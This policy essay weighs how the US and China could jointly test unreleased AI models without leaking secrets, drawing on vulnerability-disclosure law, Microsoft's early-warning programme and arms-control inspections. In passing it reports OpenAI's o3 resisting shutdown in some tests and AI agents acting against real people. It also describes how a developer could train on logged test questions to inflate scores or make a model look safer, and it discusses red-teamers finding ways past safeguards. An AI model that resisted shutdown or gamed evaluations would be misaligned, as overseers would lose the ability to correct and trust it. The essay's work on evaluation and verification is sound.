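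American officials could misjudge Chinese AI in the same way. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, David Sacks estimated in June 2026 that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, but Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought it "quite possible" that China privately had very strong models. A joint test would replace some of this guesswork with a measurement, which is easier to believe than a developer's own claims. It would not fully resolve Stamos's concern, though, because testing one unreleased model can't prove that the developer has no better one.

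More accurate information could also alarm a country that has underestimated its rival and lead it to speed up its own AI development. Guest and Williams suspect that governments tend to overestimate rivals because security agencies plan for the worst. But they note that ChatGPT surprised many governments, and that the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is often described as China's "Sputnik moment".

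Even an accurate score may leave out what developers most need to know, which is whether their rivals will stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) argues that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, firms would prefer to stop only if their rivals stop too. If they can't monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition. The DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu reasoned similarly in a September 2026 post. He saw no point in slowing down because other companies' models would "develop all the same", in Zhang's translation. A high or low score for one American model would not have answered his objection, but reliable evidence that American developers had paused might have.

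### Enough transparency to verify, but not to threaten

An agreement to pause would need monitoring, which reveals more than whether the other side is complying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main reason countries seldom agree to limit weapons. An agreement works only if inspectors are likely enough to catch cheating and what they learn doesn't give their own side too great a military advantage. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

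Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War. Coe and Vaynman argue that it had nothing to hide by then, but feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections Iraq did accept never convinced the world that its weapons programmes had ended. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which countries could count through espionage without inspections. Most Cold War agreements were similarly limited to weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

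Released AI models are like those warships in that each country can test the other's without permission, but testing unreleased models requires consent. The trade-off may be especially severe for unreleased models. An inspector counting missiles at a base can try not to look at anything else there, but one checking whether a model exceeds an agreed capability threshold has to measure the capability the developer wants to keep secret.

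### Measuring the leak in weeks

A rival's gain from seeing a score early is easiest to measure as lead time, which is how much sooner it learns the score than it otherwise would have. If testers get access to a model eight weeks before its release, the rival gains at most eight weeks, or six if the tests take two weeks to produce a score.

Eight weeks is between a fifth and a third of the lead Sacks estimated. The rival would close that much of the gap only if it could turn every week of warning into a week of progress. That is unlikely, because the rival would still have to find the method, obtain the computing power and train a model. A rival already working on the same ability might gain nothing.

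If a developer never releases a model, the rival's advance warning lasts until the developer announces the result or the rival learns of a similar ability from somewhere else. The announcement therefore matters as much as the release. Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the general public, but a rival who had tested it two weeks before Anthropic described its abilities on 7 April would have gained only two weeks' warning of them.

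A rival would learn more from secret tests if developers became less open about their best models. Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs, predicted after the Mythos announcement that once companies stopped offering their best models publicly, competitors would struggle even to learn how those models solved problems. In an extreme case, a developer might use a model only internally, to speed up its own research. A rival that learned the model's score could then infer that AI research was about to accelerate, months before any product revealed it.

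### Evidence on whether disclosure speeds a race

The developers' own records would be the best evidence. Researchers could look for abilities that one company achieved in secret and announced months later, then check when its competitors moved staff and computing power towards the same abilities. If the shift came soon after the announcement, disclosure probably sped them up, but if their effort had been growing steadily since before then, it would probably have kept growing anyway. Z.ai's and Moonshot's records from before and after 7 April would be especially useful. They could also show whether either company shortened its safety testing, the danger in the formal models.

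Experiments could help separate these effects. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players in a simplified race developed less safely when they fell behind. If real developers behave this way, telling one that it is far behind may not persuade it to give up the race and develop more carefully. In an experiment on joint testing, researchers could show some groups their rivals' exact progress, others a rough estimate and others nothing, while varying how much a small lead improved the chance of winning. The results would support Emery-Xu and colleagues' theory if exact knowledge increased risk-taking only when small leads were decisive.

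Someone would still have to estimate how decisive a lead in AI is. Sales records could help by showing how many customers a company gained while its model was ahead and how many it kept after competitors caught up. The military value of a lead would be much harder to observe.

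## Where reports of weaknesses go, and what testers' questions give away

A report of a weakness shows a rival how to attack a model, whereas a capability score shows only how strong it is. The developer needs the report urgently, but anyone else who reads it can do harm until the developer repairs the flaw. After that, an attacker usually has little use for the report. The danger therefore depends mostly on who sees it first and how long the repair takes.

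Although attackers can't reach an unreleased model, a report about its flaw could help them attack several released models, which may have the same flaw. In September, OpenAI found that other developers' models shared the flaw that distillers had exploited in its own. Repairs can also be incomplete, for example if a developer trains a model to refuse one harmful request but not a reworded version.

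Developers of open-weight models have to fix weaknesses before release. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company was worried about how well the model could find and exploit software flaws.

That ability creates another kind of weakness report, because a model searching real code for testers may find flaws in other companies' products. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media UK. A joint cyber test could produce a similar list of flaws in software that people in both countries may depend on.

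### China's two-day rule

In July 2021 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and two other government bodies issued rules on vulnerabilities in "network products", which include hardware and software. The rules took effect that September. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, by Duan and Xie, explains that a company's duties depend on its role. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

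| Role | Main duties | Example in a joint test |
|---|---|---|
| Product provider | Repair the flaw and report it to MIIT within two days | Moonshot, after American testers find a bug in its software |
| Network operator | Verify and repair the flaw | A Chinese cloud company that runs the software |
| Outside researcher | Don't publish the flaw before the provider acts, or send it abroad to anyone but the provider | A Chinese evaluator that finds a bug in Anthropic's software |

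Lawyers disagree on whether network operators must report flaws too. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *Cybersecurity 2026* that operators must, also within two days.

The rules for outside researchers matter more here, because a Chinese evaluator would be one. Duan and Xie list no duty for them to report to MIIT, and say only that other organisations and individuals are encouraged to. But Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, suspect that researchers must also report flaws in other companies' products. They cite Alibaba Cloud, which Chinese regulators punished for failing to report a flaw in Log4j, a widely used program made by someone else.

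Even on the narrower reading, the rules would complicate joint testing. A Chinese evaluator could report a bug in Anthropic's software to Anthropic, but not to CAISI until the bug became public. If CAISI told Moonshot about a bug, Moonshot would have two days to inform the ministry.

According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, a provider's report to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) must identify the product and version and describe the flaw's technical characteristics, harm and scope. MIIT passes reports to the Ministry of Public Security and to CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency team. Cary and Del Rosso found that organisations with access to the emergency team's database included a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and a known military contractor.

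The delay before a patch could be long enough for an attack. Cary and Del Rosso cite a figure of nine days between report and patch in 2018 and 2019. If a provider took that long and told the ministry on the second day, officials would know about the flaw for a week before customers had a fix.

It is harder to establish whether Chinese hackers use these reports. Cary and Del Rosso relied largely on regulations and membership lists, which show how a report could reach an intelligence agency but not that a particular report led to an attack. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future analyzed statistics from a separate database run by the Ministry of State Security and found that the ministry had probably delayed publishing serious flaws so that its hackers could use them. Microsoft later said an increase in Chinese attacks using previously unknown flaws was a "likely" result of the 2021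 rules, but it had less than a year of data.

*China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, goes further and states as fact that the Ministry of State Security exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government. That may well be true, but the public evidence on the new reporting system is mostly circumstantial.

### Whether the rules cover AI models

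The 2021 rules cover bugs in the software around a model, such as its API. It is much less clear whether they cover a weakness in the model itself, such as a kind of prompt that gets past its safeguards. The same question arises for CVE, the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that the new ways models fail don't fit the catalogue's definition of a vulnerability. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the question, and Chinese regulators don't have to use CVE's definition.

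On 12 December 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, launched a database to collect reports of vulnerabilities specifically in AI products. Zhitong Caijing (2025) reports that CAICT will verify flaws and press providers to fix them, but mentions no duty to report.

A month later, CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) said that the industry had no agreed process for discovering, reporting, assessing and repairing AI risks, and that information about vulnerabilities was scattered across companies. CAICT would be unlikely to write this if developers already had to report every failed safeguard within two days. Trivium China's *China’s vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026) reports that the Ministry of State Security's database also flagged a surge in AI-related flaws in April 2026. But officials were particularly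 worried about OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, so this doesn't settle the question about models either.

The published rules therefore don't establish that a Chinese tester must tell the government about a way past an American model's safeguards, but an American developer should still plan for the possibility that one will. CAICT is one of four bodies that help oversee MIIT's vulnerability platform, and also works on safety tests for AI models. Another of the four has been recruiting companies to build a safety benchmark, according to BIIA's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. If either institute tested an American model, the findings could reach MIIT even without a legal duty to report them.

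### American testers and their government

The United States has no equivalent of the two-day rule. Cary and Del Rosso explain that authorities there can't compel companies or researchers to submit flaws to the public catalogue. Private evaluators such as METR mainly have to follow their contracts with developers.

However, Chinese developers would have reason to worry about American government testers. CAISI is already part of the government, and the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs several departments, one of them acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. The NSA spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. If it helped test an unreleased Chinese model, the developer could not tell whether the agency had reported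 every flaw it found.

The order also has a defensive purpose, since it calls for a clearinghouse to find and fix software vulnerabilities, according to ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). But the United States also wants undisclosed flaws for its own operations. Uren's *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (2025) discusses an Atlantic Council report that urges Washington to strengthen its supply of ways to exploit them.

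China's law makes it easier to predict where a report will go, while the American system leaves more to the tester's discretion. Under either system, a foreign developer has little assurance that an intelligence agency won't see a report before the weakness is fixed.

### Microsoft's early-warning programme

Microsoft has faced a similar problem for years. Since 2008 its Active Protections Program has given selected security companies details of flaws in Microsoft products shortly before the company releases patches, so that they can prepare defences for their customers. Some also received "proof of concept" code, which demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. At least a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the programme by 2025.

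Microsoft has publicly confirmed one breach by a Chinese member. Wee (2012), in *MAPP Update*, announced that Hangzhou DPTech had broken its non-disclosure agreement and that Microsoft had removed it. In 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking details of flaws in its Exchange email servers before a global hacking campaign, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025).

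The most serious suspicion arose in the summer of 2025, when hackers attacked SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Members of the programme had received notices about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. ProPublica reported that Microsoft's analysis found Chinese hackers exploiting SharePoint as early as 7 July, a day before Microsoft released a patch. The attackers breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons.

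Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro called a leak from a member the "likeliest scenario". The timing supports this, but other hackers might have worked out the original flaw themselves, since someone had already demonstrated it in May. BornCity's *Microsoft restricts China's early access via MAPPS to vulnerabilities* points out that Microsoft also used staff in China to maintain SharePoint, and information could have leaked through them. Microsoft investigated but did not disclose its findings, and a spokesperson mentioned "multiple working theories".

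Microsoft changed the programme in July 2025 anyway. It stopped giving proof-of-concept code to members in countries, including China, that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. These members would get a more general written description at the same time as the patch. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) treated the decision as apparent confirmation of a leak to Beijing, but Microsoft could have made the same decision based on the risk alone.

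The current rules are slightly more generous. Microsoft gives general information to members under mandatory reporting laws six hours before the patch. Other members can get guidance 24 hours or five days ahead, depending on their record. Applicants must tell Microsoft if they have any duty to report vulnerabilities to third parties. Chinese members, including Alibaba and Baidu, were still on Microsoft's public list in June 2026.

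This was a sensible compromise. Microsoft did not have to prove that any particular company had leaked, and it kept Chinese companies in the programme. But six hours leaves defenders in China less time to protect their customers, and a general description may not be enough to build a good defence.

The compromise would solve only part of the problem for AI testing. Microsoft already knew about the flaws and could decide how much to tell its partners. But a Chinese red team that discovers a weakness in an American model already has the full details, so the developer can't withhold them. Microsoft's approach is more useful when a developer wants to warn a Chinese competitor about a weakness that the competitor's models may share.

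### What the questions reveal

Testers also give information away. When they run a model on its developer's servers, the developer can log their questions and parts of their scaffold. Questions about school mathematics reveal almost nothing, but questions about weapons or cyber operations may show what the testers' government knows and fears.

A detailed question about one stage of making a weapon suggests that the testers consider that stage important and can recognise a correct answer. If testers build a task around an undisclosed software flaw, they reveal that flaw to the developer. A Chinese tester who did this on an American company's servers might also break China's ban on sending details of such flaws abroad.

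The developer can also train on the questions. Suppose a model correctly answers half the questions on a 200-question test of dangerous knowledge, and the developer has logged 60 of them. If the developer trains the model to answer all 60 correctly, the score rises from 50% to 65%, even if the model is no better at the other 140. If it trains the model to refuse them, the score falls to 35%, and the model looks safer than it is. Testers could detect either change by asking new questions, on which the model would still score about 50%.

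Bucknall and colleagues raise the broader problem that overlap between training data and test questions can inflate scores. A rival's developer might deliberately train a model on the questions, and could use them to help build a dangerous ability as well as to pass the test.

Evaluators protect the most sensitive questions mainly by keeping them secret, as the US government does with its classified cyber and nuclear tests. They can also keep the answer key on their own computers, save some questions for later rounds, or replace dangerous materials with harmless ones that require similar skills.

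These precautions help, but the model still has to receive the question. A developer can promise not to keep the question, but the testers would struggle to check that it hadn't. Secure enclaves could let a model answer without its developer seeing the question, and Bucknall and colleagues cite early experiments with private test data.

Once a Chinese open-weight model is released, American testers can ask it classified questions on their own machines. Before release, they could do this only if the developer gave them the weights. Otherwise they would have to use less sensitive questions and might miss the dangers that most concern their government.

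### Which reports can cross the border

Reports of misbehaviour that doesn't depend on an attacker are the easiest to share. A report that an AI agent ignored an instruction to shut down lets other developers check for the same problem but gives a hacker little help. CAICT, in China, already cites an American experiment in which OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests, despite being told to allow it.

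A tester who finds a way past a model's safeguards should report it directly to the developer, immediately and in full. The developer needs the details to repair the model, and delay helps only someone who wants to exploit the flaw. The developer should also check its released models, because the tester may have to pass the report to a government. Other organisations should get the details only after the developer has repaired every affected model it still controls. If people already have copies of a vulnerable open-weight model, the details may never be safe to share widely.

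Testing must start early enough to leave time for repairs. If it finishes the day before release, the rival could be left with a working attack on a model that millions of people are about to use. The developer could agree not to release the model until it has fixed the serious flaws, but this would give the rival some influence over the release date.

Testers should report flaws in other companies' software only to the companies that make it until a patch is available. China's rules permit a Chinese tester to report a flaw to the software's maker, but may also require or encourage a report to MIIT. A joint cyber test should therefore use simulated networks and planted flaws instead of searching real software for new ones.

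Detailed reports about weapons are the hardest to share safely, because they remain dangerous after the model is repaired. If a transcript contains a correct answer to a difficult problem in making a biological weapon, that answer is still useful after the model has learned to refuse the question. The tester could tell the developer which broad subject needs stronger safeguards, but should not send the question or the answer to a rival developer at any stage.

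## Sharing findings in less detail and limiting what testers can keep

Testers could also trim findings other than weapons reports before sharing them. Reduced fidelity means reporting a finding in less detail than the tester has, as Microsoft did when it replaced working attack code with general descriptions for some of its partners. But someone may need the missing details to judge or fix the danger, and trimming a report doesn't limit what the tester remembers or has saved.

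### From a verdict to a full transcript

Suppose a tester has an unreleased model attempt a simulated network attack 100 times. The result could reach the tester's government in at least six forms.

| Form of the finding | Safety use it still serves | Leak that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail: "below the agreed threshold" | Triggers or lifts a precaution that both sides have promised | Whether the dangerous ability exists |
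| Band: "level 2 of 4" | Gives some warning before a threshold and helps match safeguards to abilities | Roughly who is ahead, and when a model moves up a level |
| Score: "19 of 100 attempts succeeded" | Shows trends and how much a safeguard helps | The size of the lead and the rate of progress |
| Description of the failure: "the filter misses requests spread over several messages" | Lets other developers look for the same flaw | A starting point for attackers |
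| Redacted transcript: the steps without the working commands | Lets an outsider check the tester's judgement | The model's general approach and parts of the scaffold |
| Full transcript | Lets others reproduce the failure and find grading errors | Training material, attack methods and elicitation methods |

The developer should get the full transcript in any case, since its own model wrote most of the text. The less detailed forms are for everyone else. Their order is only approximate, because a score reveals more about the race between developers than a description of a failure does, but the description is more useful to a hacker.

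Coarse reports are least reliable near a threshold. Suppose the two sides agree that a model fails if it succeeds in 20 or more of 100 attempts, and the model's true success rate is 22%. It will succeed fewer than 20 times by chance in more than a quarter of such tests, and the report will record a pass. A government that saw a score of 19 would know to worry. A third verdict, "too close to call", would give much the same warning without revealing the exact score.

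Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 had this problem. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which had read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

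The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. A reader who saw only "not yet" would not have known that the judgment was close.

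### How much a report can carry

Information theory gives a rough way to compare these formats. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and a report that can take *N* different forms carries at most log₂ *N* bits. For a test that covers eight risk areas, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, the limits are:

| Format for each area | Possible reports | Maximum information |
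|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2⁸ = 256 | 8 bits |
| Pass, fail or too close to call | 3⁸ = 6,561 | about 13 bits |
| Four bands | 4⁸ = 65,536 | 16 bits |
| Whole-number percentage, 0 to 100 | 101⁸ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | about 53 bits |

By the same measure, one transcript of 50,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry up to about 830,000 bits. Real text is much more predictable, so the true figure is far lower, but it is still vastly more than 53 bits. Nobody can train a useful model on 53 bits, so even exact percentages are safe from distillation, and reducing them to bands or verdicts adds no protection against it.

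The limits in the table assume that every outcome is equally likely. If everyone is already 95% sure that a model will pass in a given area, the verdict carries only 0.29 bits on average. A pass would carry 0.07 bits, because people already expected it, while a fail would carry 4.3 bits.

But the number of bits a tester learns doesn't measure the information's value, because a single verdict can be the secret. If a Chinese tester had learned in March 2026 that an American model could complete a simulated takeover of a corporate network, that one "yes" would have contained much of what alarmed Beijing when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. It would have been worth more than 53 bits about a model that everyone already understood.

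A tester can also combine verdicts to work out the score if it can choose a new threshold for each test. It can ask whether the score is above 50%, then above 75% or 25%, and so on. Seven answers are enough to find any whole-number percentage, because 2⁷ is 128 and there are only 101 possibilities. Both sides should therefore fix the thresholds before testing starts and change them only by agreement.

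Repeated tests can reveal how fast a developer is improving even when the thresholds never move. Suppose monthly reports put a company's best model at level 2 in January, level 3 in July and level 4 in October. If the levels are evenly spaced, the company has roughly doubled its speed, and a rival can tell this without seeing a score. More detail improves the estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR used a series of scores on Anthropic's internal capabilities index to estimate that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so even full scores leave a good deal of doubt about the size of the speed-up.

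Less frequent reports would make the trend harder for a rival to follow. Two reports a year on fixed dates would hide the month in which a model moved up a level, but they could also leave a dangerous model unreported for up to six months. One compromise is to report immediately when a model crosses a threshold and to report everything else on the fixed dates.

### What arms inspectors agreed not to see

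Arms control has long depended on inspections that reveal only what the inspectors need to know. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, limited the cameras on its surveillance flights to a ground resolution no finer than 30 centimetres, which is enough to distinguish a tank from a truck but not to study the tank's design. Bucknall and colleagues add that the observed country could inspect the aircraft before take-off to make sure it carried only the agreed sensors, and could even insist on supplying its own aircraft for the flight.

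The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a closer precedent for AI testing, because the United States and the Soviet Union had to agree on how to measure something before they could enforce a limit on it. A 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because it doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In August, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion at the Nevada test site, and in September, American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan.

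The Americans favoured a method that required access to the site. They lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and calculated the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The Soviets preferred to use seismic waves, which instruments can record from far away. The experiment let both governments compare the methods on the same explosions. They signed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

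American and Chinese testers could begin with a similar exercise. Both teams would run the same test on an open-weight model that anyone can download, so neither side would have to show the other a secret model. They would then compare scores and work out why they differed. Both teams would still have to protect their best elicitation methods, so the exercise would work better for ordinary software tasks or shutdown tests than for weapons.

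Plans for warhead inspection went furthest in limiting what inspectors would see. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on ways to confirm that a closed container held plutonium from a weapon without revealing the weapon's design. A detector would measure the radiation, and a computer inside a sealed box, known as an information barrier, would compare the reading with agreed criteria, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The inspector would see only a green or red light. The three parties built prototypes but never put the system into routine use.

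The host worries that a yes-or-no box secretly records the measurements, while the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to give a passing result. Britain and Norway later developed an information barrier together to address these worries. Another solution is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take apart.

### Why a model is harder to inspect than a warhead

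Inspectors can identify plutonium because it emits gamma rays at known energies, which its owner can't change. There is no agreed equivalent for identifying a dangerous AI model. A hash, or digital fingerprint, of the weights can prove that two copies are identical, but it doesn't show what the model can do, and even slight further training changes it. Testers have to infer an ability from the model's behaviour, and what they find depends on how hard they try to draw it out.

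A verdict on a model also goes out of date faster than a verdict on a warhead. A warhead stays the same after inspection, but a developer can give a model new tools, a better scaffold or another round of training the day after the test. Any agreement would therefore have to specify which changes require a new test. The list should include changes that could make the old verdict wrong, but not so many minor ones that testing becomes constant.

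Another difference is that an Open Skies camera never captured the finer detail, so the observing country had none to hide or leak, whereas a red-teamer reads everything the model writes and then reports a summary. Summarizing therefore removes detail only for people who have to rely on the report.

Researchers from both countries are now working on some of these problems. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) consider how to turn broad aims for AI governance into concrete, checkable claims. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and recommend research on verification methods that both countries can trust. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and still need testing.

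### Keeping testers from taking the rest home

A developer can make testers work in a supervised room, on its own computers, without phones or an outside connection. This protects well against distillation, because nobody can memorise a billion tokens. It works less well against the loss of ideas, because a tester can easily remember that the model completed an attack, or that it did better after writing down lessons from failed attempts. Supervision also exposes more of the testers' methods to the developer.

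A duty to delete transcripts, like the one in OpenAI and Anthropic's unsigned agreement, takes less work but mostly depends on trust. Deletion can also destroy evidence, such as the logs in which AISI found agents acting against real people and organisations. A safer arrangement would leave an encrypted copy with the developer and require keys from both sides to open it.

Attackers can steal what even honest testers keep. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by accident, but they failed. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. A joint US–China test would be a much more attractive target.

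Query caps limit how much material a tester can collect, but a cap low enough to prevent distillation might also prevent a proper test. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 conversations, 500 conversations have only a 39% chance of revealing it, and a tester needs about 3,000 to raise that to 95%. Long agent transcripts are the most useful to a rival, so it makes sense to allow many short conversations and cap only the long tasks.

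The two governments could also send a neutral tester, perhaps from a third country, and receive only its conclusions, so that neither rival sees the transcripts. The tester would need to be as good as AISI or METR, and both sides would have to believe that no one, including the other government, could pressure it. It would also hold secrets from both countries, which would make theft a bigger problem.

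A neutral tester can't protect a result by pooling it with others when only two countries take part. If it reports that one of two models failed, an American developer that knows its own model passed can tell that the Chinese one failed. Pooling works better with more participants. METR's pilot in early 2026 covered four companies in one public report. If that report had said that one of four unnamed models failed, each company whose model passed would have known only that the failure was among the other three.

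### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave can recreate the limited camera of Open Skies, because only the agreed result ever leaves the machine. An enclave is protected hardware that encrypts what it is working on, so that even the machine's operator can't read it. A joint test would use one in several steps:

1. The two sides write and inspect a program that asks the model the questions, grades the answers and prints a verdict.
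2. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies exactly what it is running.
3. The developer checks the attestation, then sends the model's weights in encrypted form. The tester does the same with the questions.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test, releases the verdict and erases the rest.

The developer never sees the questions, and the tester never sees the model or its answers. In this setup, the number of bits released is a guaranteed limit on what can leak, even if one side hid malicious code in the program. Eight pass-or-fail verdicts could reveal at most 8 bits of the other side's secrets per run. The two sides would also have to fix the number of runs and when results appear, since a malicious program could encode information in a delay.

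Trials so far have been small. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a pilot with Anthropic and AISI that used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of a secret one. The pilot demonstrated the procedure, but GPT-2 is thousands of times smaller than a frontier model and contains nothing dangerous to keep secret.

Slower computing is probably not the main obstacle. Phala Network, which sells confidential computing, measured the slowdown it causes on Nvidia's H100 chip in 2024 and found that it was less than 7% for most typical language-model queries. It was close to zero for large models, because most of the delay comes from encrypting data on its way into and out of the chip. However, those measurements used one chip at a time, and a frontier model needs many working together. Inspecting the program to both sides' satisfaction would also take expert time.

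Physical attacks are a bigger worry. In October 2025 researchers, including teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue, described an attack called TEE.fail. They connected less than $1,000 of equipment between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves. They could then forge attestations, including ones meant to verify Nvidia's protected chips. Intel and AMD don't promise to protect against attackers who can open the machine. That may be acceptable for a cloud customer, but in a joint test the machine's host could be the party the enclave is supposed to keep out.

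A guarded site in a third country would reduce that danger, but both sides would still have to trust the chip's maker, which is likely to be American. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors, but Chinese officials who suspect an ordinary Nvidia chip won't easily accept an attestation signed by one.

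Enclaves work better for a fixed list of questions with clear answers than for human red-teaming. Red-teamers read each reply before deciding what to try next, which they can't do if the replies never leave the machine. The two sides could put an automated attacker inside the enclave, but nobody could then read the transcripts to check whether it had failed for a trivial reason, such as a broken tool.

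### What Anthropic and OpenAI let their assessors publish

American developers are already negotiating with evaluators who don't come from a rival over how much detail they can share and what they can keep. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that in private both companies sought control over publication and worried that evaluators working in their offices might take secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

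Anthropic announced its terms two days after that report. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic chose to show that information to outsiders who would publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

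Six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Under the publication rules quoted by Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

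Anthropic had wider powers to redact METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It could remove any non-public information, although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. The redactions removed most of the assessment's key evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing their contents. The narrower October categories may lead to fewer redactions, but "model architecture" could still cover a lot.

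On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on 4 December that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. A Chinese ministry would have little chance of seeing evidence that Anthropic withholds from a committee of an allied parliament.

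OpenAI's assessors work under tighter limits. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets out protocols for a secure on-site environment, conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and publication delays. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce gives more detail about its six weeks of access. OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw reasoning, but can't publish any results about internal-only models. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

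Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information based on talks with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how each refusal or redaction limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these limits as an essential part of the deal.

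Critics think OpenAI has restricted its assessors too much. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

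Redacting a report hides details from its readers, but the tester has already seen them. OpenAI and Anthropic can accept that because they chose the testers and could sue them. A cooling-off period might keep an American evaluator from joining a competitor for a while, but the Chinese government could question a Chinese evaluator as soon as they returned home. A joint test would therefore have to protect sensitive information mainly by limiting what testers see and keep.

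The right of testers to say what they were not given would also work well between rivals. If a Chinese tester could say "we asked for the reasoning traces and the developer refused", the Chinese government would know how much to rely on the result, and the statement would reveal almost nothing about the model.

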